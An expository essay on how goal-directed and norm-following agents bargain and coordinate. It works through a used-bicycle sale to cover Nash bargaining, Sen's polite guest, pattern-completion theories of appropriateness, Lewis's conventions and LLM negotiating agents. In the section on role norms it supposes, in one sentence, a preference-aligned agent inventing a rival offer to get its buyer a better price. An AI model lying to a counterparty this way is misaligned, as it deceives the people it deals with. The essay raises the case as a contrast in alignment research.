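# How norm-following agents without fixed objectives bargain and coordinate

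## Background on coordination, bargaining and norms

Bargaining is how parties who would all gain from a deal settle its terms when each prefers different ones. Most formal theories of bargaining assume that each party pursues a fixed objective. But people often ask instead for what is customary, or for what someone in their position should ask for, and software agents can do the same.

Suppose the seller of a used bicycle will accept no less than 40, the buyer will pay no more than 80, and each sends an agent to haggle. The buyer's agent is told only to get the best price it can. The seller's agent has no such target and acts as a decent seller would. It asks for 70, answers questions about the rust honestly, and meets any offer halfway. The buyer's agent can therefore lower the price from 60 to 45 by offering 20 instead of 50.

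Can the two agents agree when only one of them is trying to reach a particular result? What happens if both follow norms, but the buyer's agent bases the price on what the seller originally paid, less wear, while the seller's agent bases it on what similar bicycles sell for? Will an agent with a goal take advantage of one without, as the offer of 20 suggests it could? The vocabulary for answering these questions comes mostly from game theory, which economists and mathematicians developed with agents that pursue a goal, as the buyer's does, in mind.

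### Preferences, games and equilibria

An agent has preferences if it can rank outcomes as better or worse. A *utility function* represents this ranking by giving better outcomes higher numbers. In an ordinal utility function, only the order of the numbers matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of three bundles of goods that score 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. A cardinal function also carries information about the size of the gaps, which matters when the agent compares lotteries over outcomes. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) listed the conditions an agent must meet to have a cardinal function. The agent can compare any two prospects, and its comparisons are transitive. If it ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Replacing a prospect in a lottery with an equally good one leaves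 the lottery equally good. The preferences of such an agent fit a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

A *game* is any situation in which an agent's best action depends on how it expects others to act. A strategy is a player's full plan for playing the game. A set of strategies, one per player, is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player could do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. A Nash equilibrium need not be Pareto-optimal. Suppose two players each pick "high" or "low", and each gets 10 if both pick high, 1 if both pick low, and nothing if they differ. Both picking low is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would get nothing, but both would be better off if they both picked high.

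The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if there is no deal. Here the seller keeps the bicycle and the buyer keeps the money.

### Three kinds of game

In a *pure coordination problem*, several outcomes are equally good for each party, and the parties reach one only if their choices match. Suppose two agents keep a shared stock list and must label the same item with the same word. Each cell gives the payoff of the agent choosing the row, then that of the agent choosing the column.

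| | "bike" | "cycle" |
|---|---|---|
| **"bike"** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **"cycle"** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a *bargaining problem*, the parties still need to coordinate, but they disagree about which outcome to coordinate on. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) defines it as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. Its example is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers.

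| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the two cannot settle on a concert and each randomises separately, in equilibrium each picks their own favourite three times in five. They then end up together less than half the time and average 1.2 each, which is less than either would get by agreeing to the other's favourite. If they instead let the toss of a coin that both can see decide, each averages 2.5. The coin works so well because the game is symmetric. When the good outcomes differ in total payoff as well as in who gains, several plausible principles of fairness may support different outcomes.

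The bicycle sale is a bargaining problem whose payoff table has many more cells. Suppose each agent names a price and they trade only if the prices match. Then every matching price from 40 to 80 is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, so neither equilibrium nor Pareto optimality determines which price they agree on.

A *social dilemma* poses a different problem, because each party has a reason to abandon the outcome that both prefer to the equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two robbers separately. If one confesses and the other refuses, the confessor goes free and the other serves ten years. Each serves five years if both confess and two years if both refuse. The Encyclopedia assigns payoffs of 4 to going free, 3 to two years, 2 to five years and 0 to ten years.

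| | Confess | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Confess** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Refuse** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Each player gets more by confessing, whether the other confesses (2 instead of 0) or stays silent (4 instead of 3). Both therefore confess and get 2, although both would have got 3 by staying silent. Promising beforehand to stay silent does not help, because a player who believes the other's promise still gains by breaking its own. The bicycle sale becomes the same kind of dilemma once the buyer and seller have agreed, if they are to post the money and the bicycle on the same day and neither can punish the other for cheating.

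These differences affect what a shared rule would have to do. For the stock list, any rule works as long as both agents have the same one. A rule for haggling also has to either favour one agent or treat both equally, and agents have to keep following a rule for posting the money even when they are tempted to break it.

### How two maximisers split a surplus

At any price between 40 and 80 the sale creates a surplus of 40, and the price divides it. Nash's answer to how two maximisers should divide a surplus was to choose the deal that makes the product of their gains over the disagreement point as large as possible. If *u* stands for utility and *d* for utility at the disagreement point, they maximise

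(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

Suppose for now that each side values every unit of money equally throughout the range. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 80 − *p*. The product of these gains is 10 × 30 = 300 at a price of 50 and 30 × 10 = 300 at 70. It is highest at 60, where it is 20 × 20 = 400 and each side gets half the surplus.

Nash derived the product from three conditions on a reasonable solution. The parties do not settle for a deal if another is better for both. If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen does not change their choice.

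The proof that these conditions suffice starts by rescaling both utilities so that the deal with the largest product of gains becomes (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that sum to more than 2, since a lottery mixing such a deal with (1, 1) could push the product above 1. All the deals therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two parties and has one side on the line where the gains sum to 2. If the whole square were available, the first two conditions would select (1, 1). The actual set of deals is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by the remaining condition it is also the choice there.

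Equal division results from using money, and it disappears under barter. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. These gains can't be compared to determine who did better, because each scale has an arbitrary unit. Doubling all of Bill's numbers would not change the solution.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same result by modelling the haggling itself. In his model, two parties take turns making offers, and the surplus is worth less to them with each round of delay. If its value to both falls by a tenth each round, the party who makes the first offer gets about 21 of the 40, and the other accepts 19 at once. The less value is lost each round, the closer the split comes to 20 each. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026)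 uses Rubinstein's derivation as a benchmark for software negotiators.

### What the calculation needs

The result of Nash's formula depends on the set of possible deals, the disagreement point and each party's cardinal utility function. If another buyer has already offered the seller 50, the price rises from 60 to 65. If instead the buyer is cautious, so that its utility rises with the square root of the money it saves, the price rises to about 67, even though neither party's limit has changed. Nash also assumed that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining and that each fully knows the other's tastes.

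The prices at which the bicycle can change hands don't depend on what the agents are like, nor does the fact that it stays in the seller's garage if the talks fail. But the agents may not have utility functions. The seller's agent has a floor of 40, but that may be a rule from the owner and need not be the price at which selling and keeping are equally good. The agent may have no view on whether going from 55 to 60 is worth as much as going from 60 to 65. Its standards may class 60 as a normal price and 75 as too much for a rusty frame, so that it would accept 60 and turn down 75. No utility function that always rises with money fits that behaviour.

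A more elaborate utility function might describe the decent seller's behaviour. Many economists, following Paul Samuelson, use "utility" for whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this makes it a tautology that agents maximise utility. In this sense, a decent seller who behaves consistently enough has a utility function like anyone else. Calling an agent *norm-following* is a claim about how it chooses. A norm-following agent asks what is appropriate for it in its situation, while a *goal-directed* agent picks whatever it expects to score highest on a fixed objective.

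Maximisers and norm-followers can reach the same price in a single sale. Two maximisers who value money evenly settle on 60, and so do two agents whose custom is to split the difference between their limits. If the buyer becomes cautious, the maximisers' price rises to 67, while the customary price stays at 60. The difference between the two kinds of agent also affects what is worth knowing about an opponent. In the opening example, the buyer's agent would benefit from knowing that the seller's agent meets every offer halfway, but would learn little from an estimate of how much the seller values money.

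### Norms, conventions, roles and sanctions

A *norm* is a standard of conduct that a group's members maintain by how they react when people follow or break it. A *sanction* is a reaction that encourages or discourages a kind of conduct. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, count everything from imprisonment to smiles, frowns and gossip as sanctions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that a norm exists only if the pattern of sanctioning is itself a general convention, so one neighbour's private dislike of haggling does not create a norm against it.

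Fear of sanctions does not explain every act of compliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that people often follow a norm even in complete anonymity. Other people's reactions help keep a norm alive in a group, but a particular member may follow it out of habit or because it seems right.

A *convention* is a regularity that solves a recurring coordination problem and could have been otherwise, such as driving on the right. This definition follows the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes his analysis as an arbitrary solution that is self-perpetuating, because nobody has a reason to deviate when everyone else conforms. A convention can also be a norm. For example, driving on the right is in each driver's interest, and other drivers also honk at anyone who doesn't.

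Many norms lack that support from self-interest. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that social norms work by turning the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination problem with two equilibria, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. When people expect one another to cooperate, and believe that others expect it of them, cheating a cooperator is no longer the most attractive outcome. Because the change depends on these expectations, a player who is unsure whether a stranger follows the norm does not know which of the two games it is playing.

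A *role norm* applies to an agent because of its position, such as buyer's agent, mediator or judge. Leibo and colleagues note that the same act can be proper for a judge and improper for a litigant. Mentioning the bicycle's rust is a role norm for sellers, but a buyer who knows the bicycle is worth more than the asking price may have no matching duty to say so.

### Agents that make deals for people

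Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, expected that machine agents would often act for particular people while affecting others, and that researchers would have to work out how human norms fit into these arrangements. Language models have made this problem concrete. They learn from human writing, and whoever deploys one writes a prompt that gives it a role. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) relies on Andreas's (2022) theory that a model learns to represent the kinds of people who produced its training text and that the prompt selects one of them. The study tested only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so its suggestion that every model trained on dialogue keeps to its role in this way rests on the theory.

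Such agents can receive instructions that look more like the decent seller's than like a payoff table. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, the standard prompt contains a persona, some goals and an instruction to pick the actions that best reflect the agent's "current needs and inclinations". Anthropic's *Project Deal* involved real goods. Claude, the company's model, interviewed participants about their items, asking prices and preferred style of negotiating, and their answers shaped the instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals, and their *principals*, the people they acted for, met to swap the items.

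Companies have larger sums at stake. When a firm authorises an agent to negotiate, the agent's offers and acceptances fix the terms of the contract. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points to procurement, where software can bargain with suppliers too small to be worth a human negotiator's time. An agent that makes a systematic mistake then repeats it across all those contracts. The study compares its agents' behaviour with the equilibrium that perfectly rational maximisers would reach, to find out whether the agents serve their principals.

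Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 so that one organisation's agent could find another's, delegate work to it and negotiate with it. Albayaydh and Zhao count more than 150 adopting organisations in 2026. The protocol fixes the format of the messages, but it sets no common standard for the deals themselves and does not check whether they are efficient or fair. Stastny and colleagues had described the likely difficulty in 2021. If two companies train their negotiating systems without consulting each other, the systems may have incompatible norms for dividing the gains when they first meet.

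## What it means to act from norms without a utility function

In the bicycle sale, the buyer's agent is goal-directed and the seller's agent is norm-following. *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen, 1998) calls the buyer's way of deciding a *logic of consequences* and the seller's a *logic of appropriateness*.

### Consequences and appropriateness

An actor who weighs consequences also considers that others are doing the same. An actor who follows the logic of appropriateness calls up a role or identity and matches its obligations to the situation. Some roles, such as a doctor's, require thinking about consequences, but others need not. Olsen and March add in *The logic of appropriateness* that people follow such rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate.

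March and Olsen were writing about states, but their contrast also has practical implications for haggling. One influences an actor who weighs consequences by changing its incentives, and an actor who follows a role by offering it a different interpretation of itself or of the situation. A buyer could move a price-maximising seller by pointing to a cheaper bicycle down the road, but might do better with the decent seller by mentioning that they are neighbours.

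March and Olsen thought that most actions involve some of each logic, and collected several accounts of how the two combine. In one, people follow whichever logic is clearer. They cite Garrett and Weingast's suggestion that norms matter more when the possible agreements differ little in who gains and when the parties are about equally powerful. The parties would then use custom to choose between 58 and 60 for the bicycle more easily than between 45 and 75. In another account, one logic sets the limits of a decision and the other fills in the details. In a third, parties start dealing with each other because it benefits them, then develop rules through experience and pass these on to their successors.

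The remaining account treats either logic as a special case of the other. Committed believers in consequences see rules as a way to avoid negotiating everything afresh, while committed believers in appropriateness see calculating one's interests as just another rule, one that applies to particular identities and situations. March and Olsen treated the two logics as separate explanations. Leibo and colleagues side with appropriateness and propose a mechanism for it.

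### An actor that completes patterns

In Leibo and colleagues' model, a person is like an actor playing that person. The actor playing Alice predicts what Alice would do, and the prediction becomes her action. The predictor is a *pattern-completion network*, which they think of as a large language model. Given some text, it assigns probabilities to possible continuations. They suggest that the human cortex does something similar.

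The actor first receives an observation in words. This goes into a *global workspace*, a temporary store that holds whatever bears on the current decision. The actor then adds to the workspace one piece at a time. Some pieces are the network's answers to questions about what is already there, such as what kind of situation this is. Others come from memory: the actor forms a query and retrieves the stored item most similar to it. Finally the network receives the collected text with a question such as "What does Alice do next?", and its continuation is the action. If *o* is the observation, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the added pieces and *p* is the network, the action *a* is a random draw from the network's probabilities:

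*a* ~ *p*( · | *o*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ).

The whole episode then goes into memory, where the actor can retrieve it as a precedent.

Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob has just asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A remembered ban on eating apples would influence her more strongly, and in many situations involving apples, while Bob's request matters only in this one. If there is a plate instead of a banana, she doesn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because the network's weights already contain that knowledge. If Alice first considers how long it is until her next meal, and the answer is a feast in an hour, she becomes more likely to eat nothing.

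Alice never assigns a value to the apple. Her liking for apples is a sentence in the workspace, and like Bob's request, it affects her action by making some continuations more likely than others. Retrieval from memory does maximise the similarity between a query and a stored item, but that similarity doesn't measure how good an outcome is.

The actor can answer several questions in sequence, with each answer becoming part of the context for the next. Leibo and colleagues call such a sequence a *decision logic* and compare two of them.

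| Logic A: rationality | Logic B: appropriateness |
|---|---|
| What are my options? | What kind of situation is this? |
| What would follow from each? | What kind of person am I? |
| Which has the highest expected value? | What does someone like me do in a situation like this? |

Under Logic B, the seller's agent might answer that this is a second-hand sale between strangers, that the agent is a decent seller, and that decent sellers meet an offer halfway.

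### Maximising as something one learns to do

Leibo and colleagues argue that people learn both lists and also choose between them by completing a pattern. In some communities Logic A is the appropriate one. Reviewers reject an economist's paper if it violates the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who decides without a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. If the workspace contains the words "The goal is to maximize quarterly profits", the goal is part of the text that the network is completing, and a network trained on business writing will continue with the sort of thing that profit-maximisers do.

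The same reasoning applies to a buyer's agent whose prompt calls it a tough negotiator. Tough negotiators in written text work out their alternatives and hold out for the best price, so an agent that continues such text will do this too. It follows norms, and maximises because its role requires it. In an ordinary sale, it may be impossible to tell apart from an agent with a fixed objective. But if the seller mentions that the bicycle belonged to a brother who has just died, the two may respond differently. An agent with a fixed objective treats this as information about how low the seller might go. The role-player may now be in a different kind of situation, where hard bargaining is no longer the likely continuation.

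How firmly an agent keeps to its role may depend on where the norm is stored. An *explicit* norm can be put into words, and it affects behaviour when it enters the workspace, as an instruction in a prompt does. An *implicit* norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, is stored in the network's weights. Leibo and colleagues argue that implicit norms usually prevail when the two conflict. They compare this with the finding that changing a language model's weights produces a behaviour more robustly than prompting does. A firm that prompts a model trained to be courteous to be ruthless should therefore expect some of the courtesy to survive.

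Leibo and colleagues report no experiments of their own and support the theory with earlier research. One study they cite looked at Hadza bow makers, who get most of the meat in their diet by hunting with their bows. The expert makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design. Most participants justified their choices by saying that it was the Hadza way or that the elders had taught them. Evidently, a maker can get good results without going through Logic A. Those results may still require optimisation somewhere, since generations of trial and error could have improved the design without any one maker understanding it.

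### Maximising within limits

In the weakest sense of "no fixed objective", an agent has an objective but may not pursue it by every means. Odelstad and Boman's *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* describes agents that rank the possible outcomes, rule out the acts their norms forbid, and take the remaining act with the best outcome. Its example is a team of robots collecting nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot tries to collect as much waste per unit of time as it can, and has a protected zone of nine squares centered on itself. If two robots' zones do not overlap, neither robot may move so that the zones share two or three squares. A robot three squares due west of another therefore may not step east, even if the most waste lies that way, and has to choose the best of its other moves.

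Bargaining theory can handle such agents with little change by treating them as maximisers whose norm rules out some deals. Suppose both sides in the bicycle sale accept a norm against charging more than 70 for a rusty frame. Nash's price stays at 60, because the norm removes only deals they would not have chosen. If the norm's limit is 55, the price falls to 55, which gives the largest product of gains still available, 15 × 25 = 375.

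### The polite guest

A guest who likes cake but does not want to seem greedy never takes the largest slice. When the host offers a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium one. When only the small and medium slices remain, she takes the small one.

This example from the economist Amartya Sen violates *contraction consistency*, or condition α, which requires an agent that chooses an option from a set to also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. The guest takes the medium slice from the set of three, but not from the set of two. No ranking of the slices can produce both choices, because the first implies that medium is at least as good as small, and the second that small is better than medium.

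Nash requires the same of a pair of bargainers, whose choice must not change when deals they did not choose are removed. A seller who chooses as the guest does would violate this condition, taking 50 for the bicycle when offered 50 or 55, but 55 when the buyer also offers 60. A buyer who knows this will not mention 60. Economists also worry that someone could use an agent's inconsistent preferences as a *money pump*, offering a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together leave it poorer.

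Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that no one can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices themselves, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. For example, a diner who takes an apple when the basket holds two, but not when it holds one, looks inconsistent to an observer who doesn't know that it is considered rude to take the last one.

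Some reversals occur because an added option gives the chooser new information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine suggests what kind of house it is. Likewise, a buyer who would pay 60 for the bicycle may walk away when the seller mentions having eleven more in the van, since the bicycles may be stolen. The buyer's preferences have not changed, because the buyer always preferred an honestly acquired bicycle to none, and none to a stolen one. The polite guest, by contrast, learns nothing about the medium slice from seeing a larger one beside it.

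One can still preserve her ranking by describing the options more fully, so that taking the medium slice when it is the largest is a different option from taking it when a larger one is there. But if each description includes every feature of the menu, no option ever appears on two menus, and contraction consistency no longer rules out any pattern of choice.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, leave the slices as they are and add the norm separately. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option that the agent may not take from that menu. The remaining options on a menu are *admissible*. An agent's choices are *norm-conditionally rationalisable* if, for some preference relation, the agent chooses from every menu exactly the admissible options that are at least as good as all the other admissible ones.

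| Slices on offer | Forbidden | Admissible | Guest takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| small, medium | medium | small | small |
| small, medium, large | large | small, medium | medium |

Once the norm is known, ranking large above medium and medium above small explains both choices. The guest prefers more cake to less and maximises within the limits the norm sets.

Bossert and Suzumura also proved that an agent's choices are norm-conditionally rationalisable if and only if the agent chooses an admissible option whenever its choices have revealed that option to be at least as good as every admissible option on the menu. Choosing an option reveals that it is at least as good as everything else that was admissible on that menu. The guest fails this test if the norm is ignored, because she reveals that the medium slice is at least as good as the small one when she takes it from three slices, yet she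 does not take it from two. She passes when the norm is included, because the medium slice is not admissible when it is the largest. If the preference relation must also be transitive, then revealing *x* at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, counts as revealing *x* at least as good as *z*.

The model allows any norm that leaves at least one option on each menu, so it can fit any set of choices. One can write a norm that forbids whatever the agent did not choose, and the choices then pass the test with a preference relation that treats all the options as equally good. The test is therefore informative only if there is independent evidence of the norm, such as how other guests react when someone takes the last apple.

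Baigent (2007), in *Choice, norms and revealed preference*, found that choices made under a norm may or may not be consistent with optimising a preference, and concluded that it is better to study particular classes of norms than norms in general. Even a simple norm can be hard to write down. Baigent and Wulf Gaertner had earlier formalised the guest's manners as taking the second-best option unless several are tied for best. Bossert and Suzumura object that this rule fails when a basket contains one apple and one orange. Under the rule, a guest who prefers apples must take the orange, but politeness gives no reason to do so, since everyone else at the table might prefer oranges.

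In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) adds that people may care about how a choice is made and who makes it, as well as about the outcome. They may also have to choose before they have made up their minds. A seller's agent might be unable to say whether 55 today is better or worse than a chance of 60 next week, but the buyer wants an answer. In Sen's model of self-imposed constraints, the agent can still choose. It first narrows the options to those it considers permissible, then takes one that no other permissible option beats, without having to establish that it is the best.

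### Preferences that form in the situation

In Leibo and colleagues' theory, an agent may have no preference until a situation prompts one, unlike the polite guest, who likes cake before she sees the plate. In their view, someone who thinks "I am the kind of person who likes rock music" is completing a pattern shaped by past experience and the norms of their social groups, rather than looking up an existing preference. Someone with different early experiences could have developed different but equally consistent tastes. Methods that infer an agent's utility function from its behaviour usually assume that the function is fixed, so they have difficulty with a person who moves from rock to electronic music.

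Changing one's preferences is different from learning a fact. A buyer who finds rust and lowers the offer still wants a good bicycle for little money. But a seller's agent might start with no view on what the bicycle is worth beyond the owner's minimum of 40. If the buyer says she is a student and needs it to get to lectures, the agent may infer that it is the kind of seller who helps students, and become content with 45. If the conversation had begun with the bicycle's racing history, the agent might have come to see itself as a dealer in collectors' pieces and held out for 75.

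Changing the order in which an agent hears the facts may show whether it has a fixed objective or forms its preferences along the way. An agent with a fixed objective should reach the same conclusion in any order, provided it processes information correctly and the order itself carries no information. An agent whose preferences form along the way may reach different conclusions.

Nash's theory is harder to apply to such an agent than to the robots or the guest, because the formula needs a utility function and this seller does not have one until the bargaining is under way. Any function that fits the seller's conduct afterwards depends partly on the conversation that the theory was supposed to predict.

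### The objection that everything is maximising

A sceptic can accept all these differences and still argue that norm-following agents have a utility function. For any such agent, we can define a function over complete histories of the world that equals 1 if the agent complied with its norms throughout and 0 otherwise. The agent acts to get 1, so it is maximising a utility function, just as the buyer's agent is. The sceptic concludes that the distinction between norm-following and goal-directed agents is empty.

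Sceptics are right that one can define a utility function that scores histories by compliance with the norms, provided the histories record everything the norms depend on, including the available options, the roles and the order in which people spoke. This is harder when norms are vague or conflict. If a seller's norms require both candour with the buyer and discretion about the owner's debts, someone has to decide which histories comply before the function can assign them values.

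It is less clear that the agent behaves as a maximiser of this function would. Suppose the decent seller's agent slips and lies about the rust. Every history from then on scores 0, so a maximiser would have no reason to be honest about the brakes, but a decent seller still would have one. Counting breaches instead solves this, but a maximiser would then tell one lie today to avoid telling two tomorrow, which a norm of honesty need not permit. Scoring each act only against the norm that applies at the time avoids this too, but the function is then just the norm with numbers attached.

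Randomness is also hard to explain with a utility function. The pattern-completing Alice might eat the apple four times out of five in the same situation. An expected-utility maximiser randomises only between options it finds equally good, so its utility function gives no reason to eat the apple four times in five rather than one time in two.

The weakest step is the last one, from maximising *some* function to being the same kind of agent as the buyer's. Suppose we apply Nash's formula to two agents with compliance functions. A sale after proper haggling scores 1 for each of them, whether the price is 50 or 60. If a polite failure to agree also scores 1, neither side gains from a deal, and the product of their gains is 0 at every price. If their norms require them to reach a deal when they can, failure scores 0 and the product is 1 at every permitted price. Either way, the formula does not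 select a price, because it needs utilities that differ between deals and a compliance function measures only whether conduct was proper.

The compliance function also doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the norm, because the only way to find out where the function equals 1 is to consult the norm. With an ordinary utility function for money, by contrast, an economist can watch a buyer accept and refuse a few gambles, estimate how cautious it is, and then use Nash's formula to predict what it will pay for a bicycle it has never seen.

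The sceptic has a point about some norm-followers. If a simple function, such as one that rises with the agent's money and falls as splits become more unequal, predicts the agent's choices across many roles and sets of options, calling the agent a maximiser is informative, even if it doesn't choose by maximising that function.

### Whether pattern completion can also fit anything

The sceptic can turn this argument against pattern completion, which, according to Leibo and colleagues, can reproduce all the behaviour that theories of reward and preference explain. Alice completes a pattern whether she saves the apple for Bob or eats it. Anyone free to invent her memories can explain whatever she does, just as someone free to invent the norm can explain any choice in Bossert and Suzumura's model.

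Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is preferable because it is simpler. Rational-choice theories assume a drive to maximise and require the modeller to supply a utility function for each context, while theirs assumes only pattern completion. But a theory with one mechanism can still have many free parameters. A utility function for the bicycle sale may need only one or two numbers, whereas a large language model has billions of weights.

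Two features of the theory do restrict it. First, it assumes that adults who share a language and culture have nearly the same network for everyday situations, and that a language model trained on enough of that culture's writing can usually stand in for that network. A researcher can therefore choose a model in advance and explain differences between people by their memories alone. Second, it defines an actor as *convention-sensitive* if changing the precedents in its memory changes what it does. An experimenter could test this by replacing some fraction of the relevant memories of one action with memories of another, and the second action should become more likely as that fraction grows. Leibo and colleagues accordingly define a convention as behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, whereas Lewis's analysis refers to an equilibrium between people's interests.

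This experiment can be run on a language-model agent by editing the text it is given. Suppose a buyer's agent has records of past sales in which buyers split the difference. The experimenter rewrites some of the records so that the buyers paid the asking price, then checks whether the agent's offers rise. A utility maximiser might also raise its offers, because the new records suggest that sellers in this market do not come down. The experimenter would therefore have to tell the agent exactly how the present seller will respond to each offer. The records are then of no use to a maximiser, so any remaining effect on the agent's offers is evidence that it follows precedent. The experimenter could also change the payoffs and leave the records alone, which should change a maximiser's offers but not those of an agent that only follows precedent.

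### Role norms as a target for AI design

*Alignment*, the effort to make AI systems behave as people would want, often takes human preferences as its target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) reject this target because they think that preferences do not capture the full content of human values, that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not settle which preferences are acceptable. They propose aligning each AI system with the normative standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and they argue that everyone with a stake in these standards should help to negotiate them.

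*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* takes a similar view from a different starting point. It describes a society as a group whose members have different objectives but live together because they have ways of resolving conflicts. On this view, aligning AI with a single objective risks imposing one group's values on the rest. The paper also argues that language models have made roles easier to specify. In 2016, researchers considered it hard to get a cleaning robot to throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, because they expected to need a reward function covering every such case. A robot built on a language model can be told to behave as a human janitor would, and tends to fail when it loses track of that role.

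The two targets can lead to different conduct when agents make deals. An agent aligned only with the buyer's preferences might invent a rival offer if the buyer would welcome the saving, but one aligned with the norms of a buyer's agent would not if those norms forbid lying to the other side. Preferences still matter in this role, because one of the duties of a buyer's agent is to get its principal a good price. Such an agent may end up maximising within limits, much like the waste-collecting robots, except that its objective is set by the role and changes with each client. The proposal also leaves the limits to be negotiated. Buyers and sellers could both gain from a common standard for their agents and still want different ones, so choosing the standard is also a bargaining problem.

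## Convention as a way to coordinate

"Bike" and "cycle" are equally good labels for the shared stock list, so each agent's choice has to depend on what the other will write. Conventions make this possible, but philosophers disagree about what agents must want and believe to have one.

### Lewis's six conditions

Lewis published his analysis in *Convention* (1969) and later revised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as six conditions that must nearly always hold for a regularity in a population to count as a convention.

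| Condition | On the stock list |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyone conforms to the regularity. | Every agent writes "bike". |
| 2. Everyone believes that the others conform. | Each agent expects the others to write "bike". |
| 3. This belief gives each of them a reason to conform. | Writing "bike" is the way to match the others. |
| 4. They prefer general conformity to slightly less than general conformity. | No agent wants even one entry to say "cycle". |
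| 5. Another regularity could also have met conditions 3 and 4. | "Cycle" would have worked as well. |
| 6. Everyone knows all this, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. | No agent suspects that another writes "bike" by accident. |

Conditions 2 and 3 make a convention self-perpetuating. Eating and sleeping are not conventions, since nobody does them because others do. Staying silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a convention either, because each robber would most like to confess while the other stays silent.

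The 1969 wording, which Smit quotes, also requires everyone to have approximately the same preferences over all combinations of actions. Agents labelling stock easily meet this requirement. A buyer and a seller meet it only if both care much more about closing a deal than about the price. The six conditions omit this requirement, so more conventions about prices can satisfy them.

### How a first solution gets picked

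Lewis's conditions explain why a convention lasts once people expect it, but not how it starts. Not every convention can start with an explicit agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that we can hardly imagine a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. David Hume gave the example of two men rowing a boat, who fall into the same stroke without promising each other anything.

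When several options would work equally well, agents can coordinate by choosing the one that stands out, an idea Lewis adopted from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described asking people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Any other place and time would have worked as well if both had chosen it, so people could not use the payoffs to decide. But the station stood out for people who were used to arriving there by train. Schelling called such an outcome a *focal point*. Lewis called this quality *salience* and counted precedent as one source of it. If two agents happened to match on "bike" yesterday, "bike" stands out today, so one chance match can start a convention.

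A norm-following agent can use focal points because finding one does not require ranking outcomes. The agent only has to work out what others would pick in the same situation, which is the kind of question Leibo and colleagues' pattern-completing actor routinely answers. The method works only if both agents have similar associations. Two people trying to meet in New York would not both choose Grand Central if one of them had never heard of it.

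### Copying without expectations

In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (2005) thinks conventions require much less than Lewis thought. She calls a pattern a natural convention if people reproduce it partly because of the weight of precedent, and not just because it works better than the alternatives. People need not be coordinating with anyone, most of them need not conform, and none of them needs a reason of the kind Lewis describes. Millikan begins with conventions that don't coordinate anything, then discusses simple ones that do, and then applies the same two features, reproduction and precedent, to language.

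Suppose the agents begin every stock entry with the item's colour because the oldest entries did. An agent that put the colour last would cause no trouble. Millikan counts putting the colour first as a convention, but Lewis does not, because no agent's reason for doing it depends on the others doing it.

A norm-following agent can satisfy Millikan's account just by copying. Lewis's conditions are harder to meet. The agent can conform and expect others to conform, and a norm such as "label things as your colleagues do" gives it a reason to conform that depends on this expectation. But it must also prefer general conformity. The polite guest, who ranks outcomes, could have this preference, but an agent that only completes patterns may not. Its principal does, since the shop's owner wants the labels to match. One could therefore say that the owners have a convention in Lewis's sense and that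 their agents carry it out by copying. But the owners may never have thought about the labels, so they may not meet Lewis's condition of mutual knowledge.

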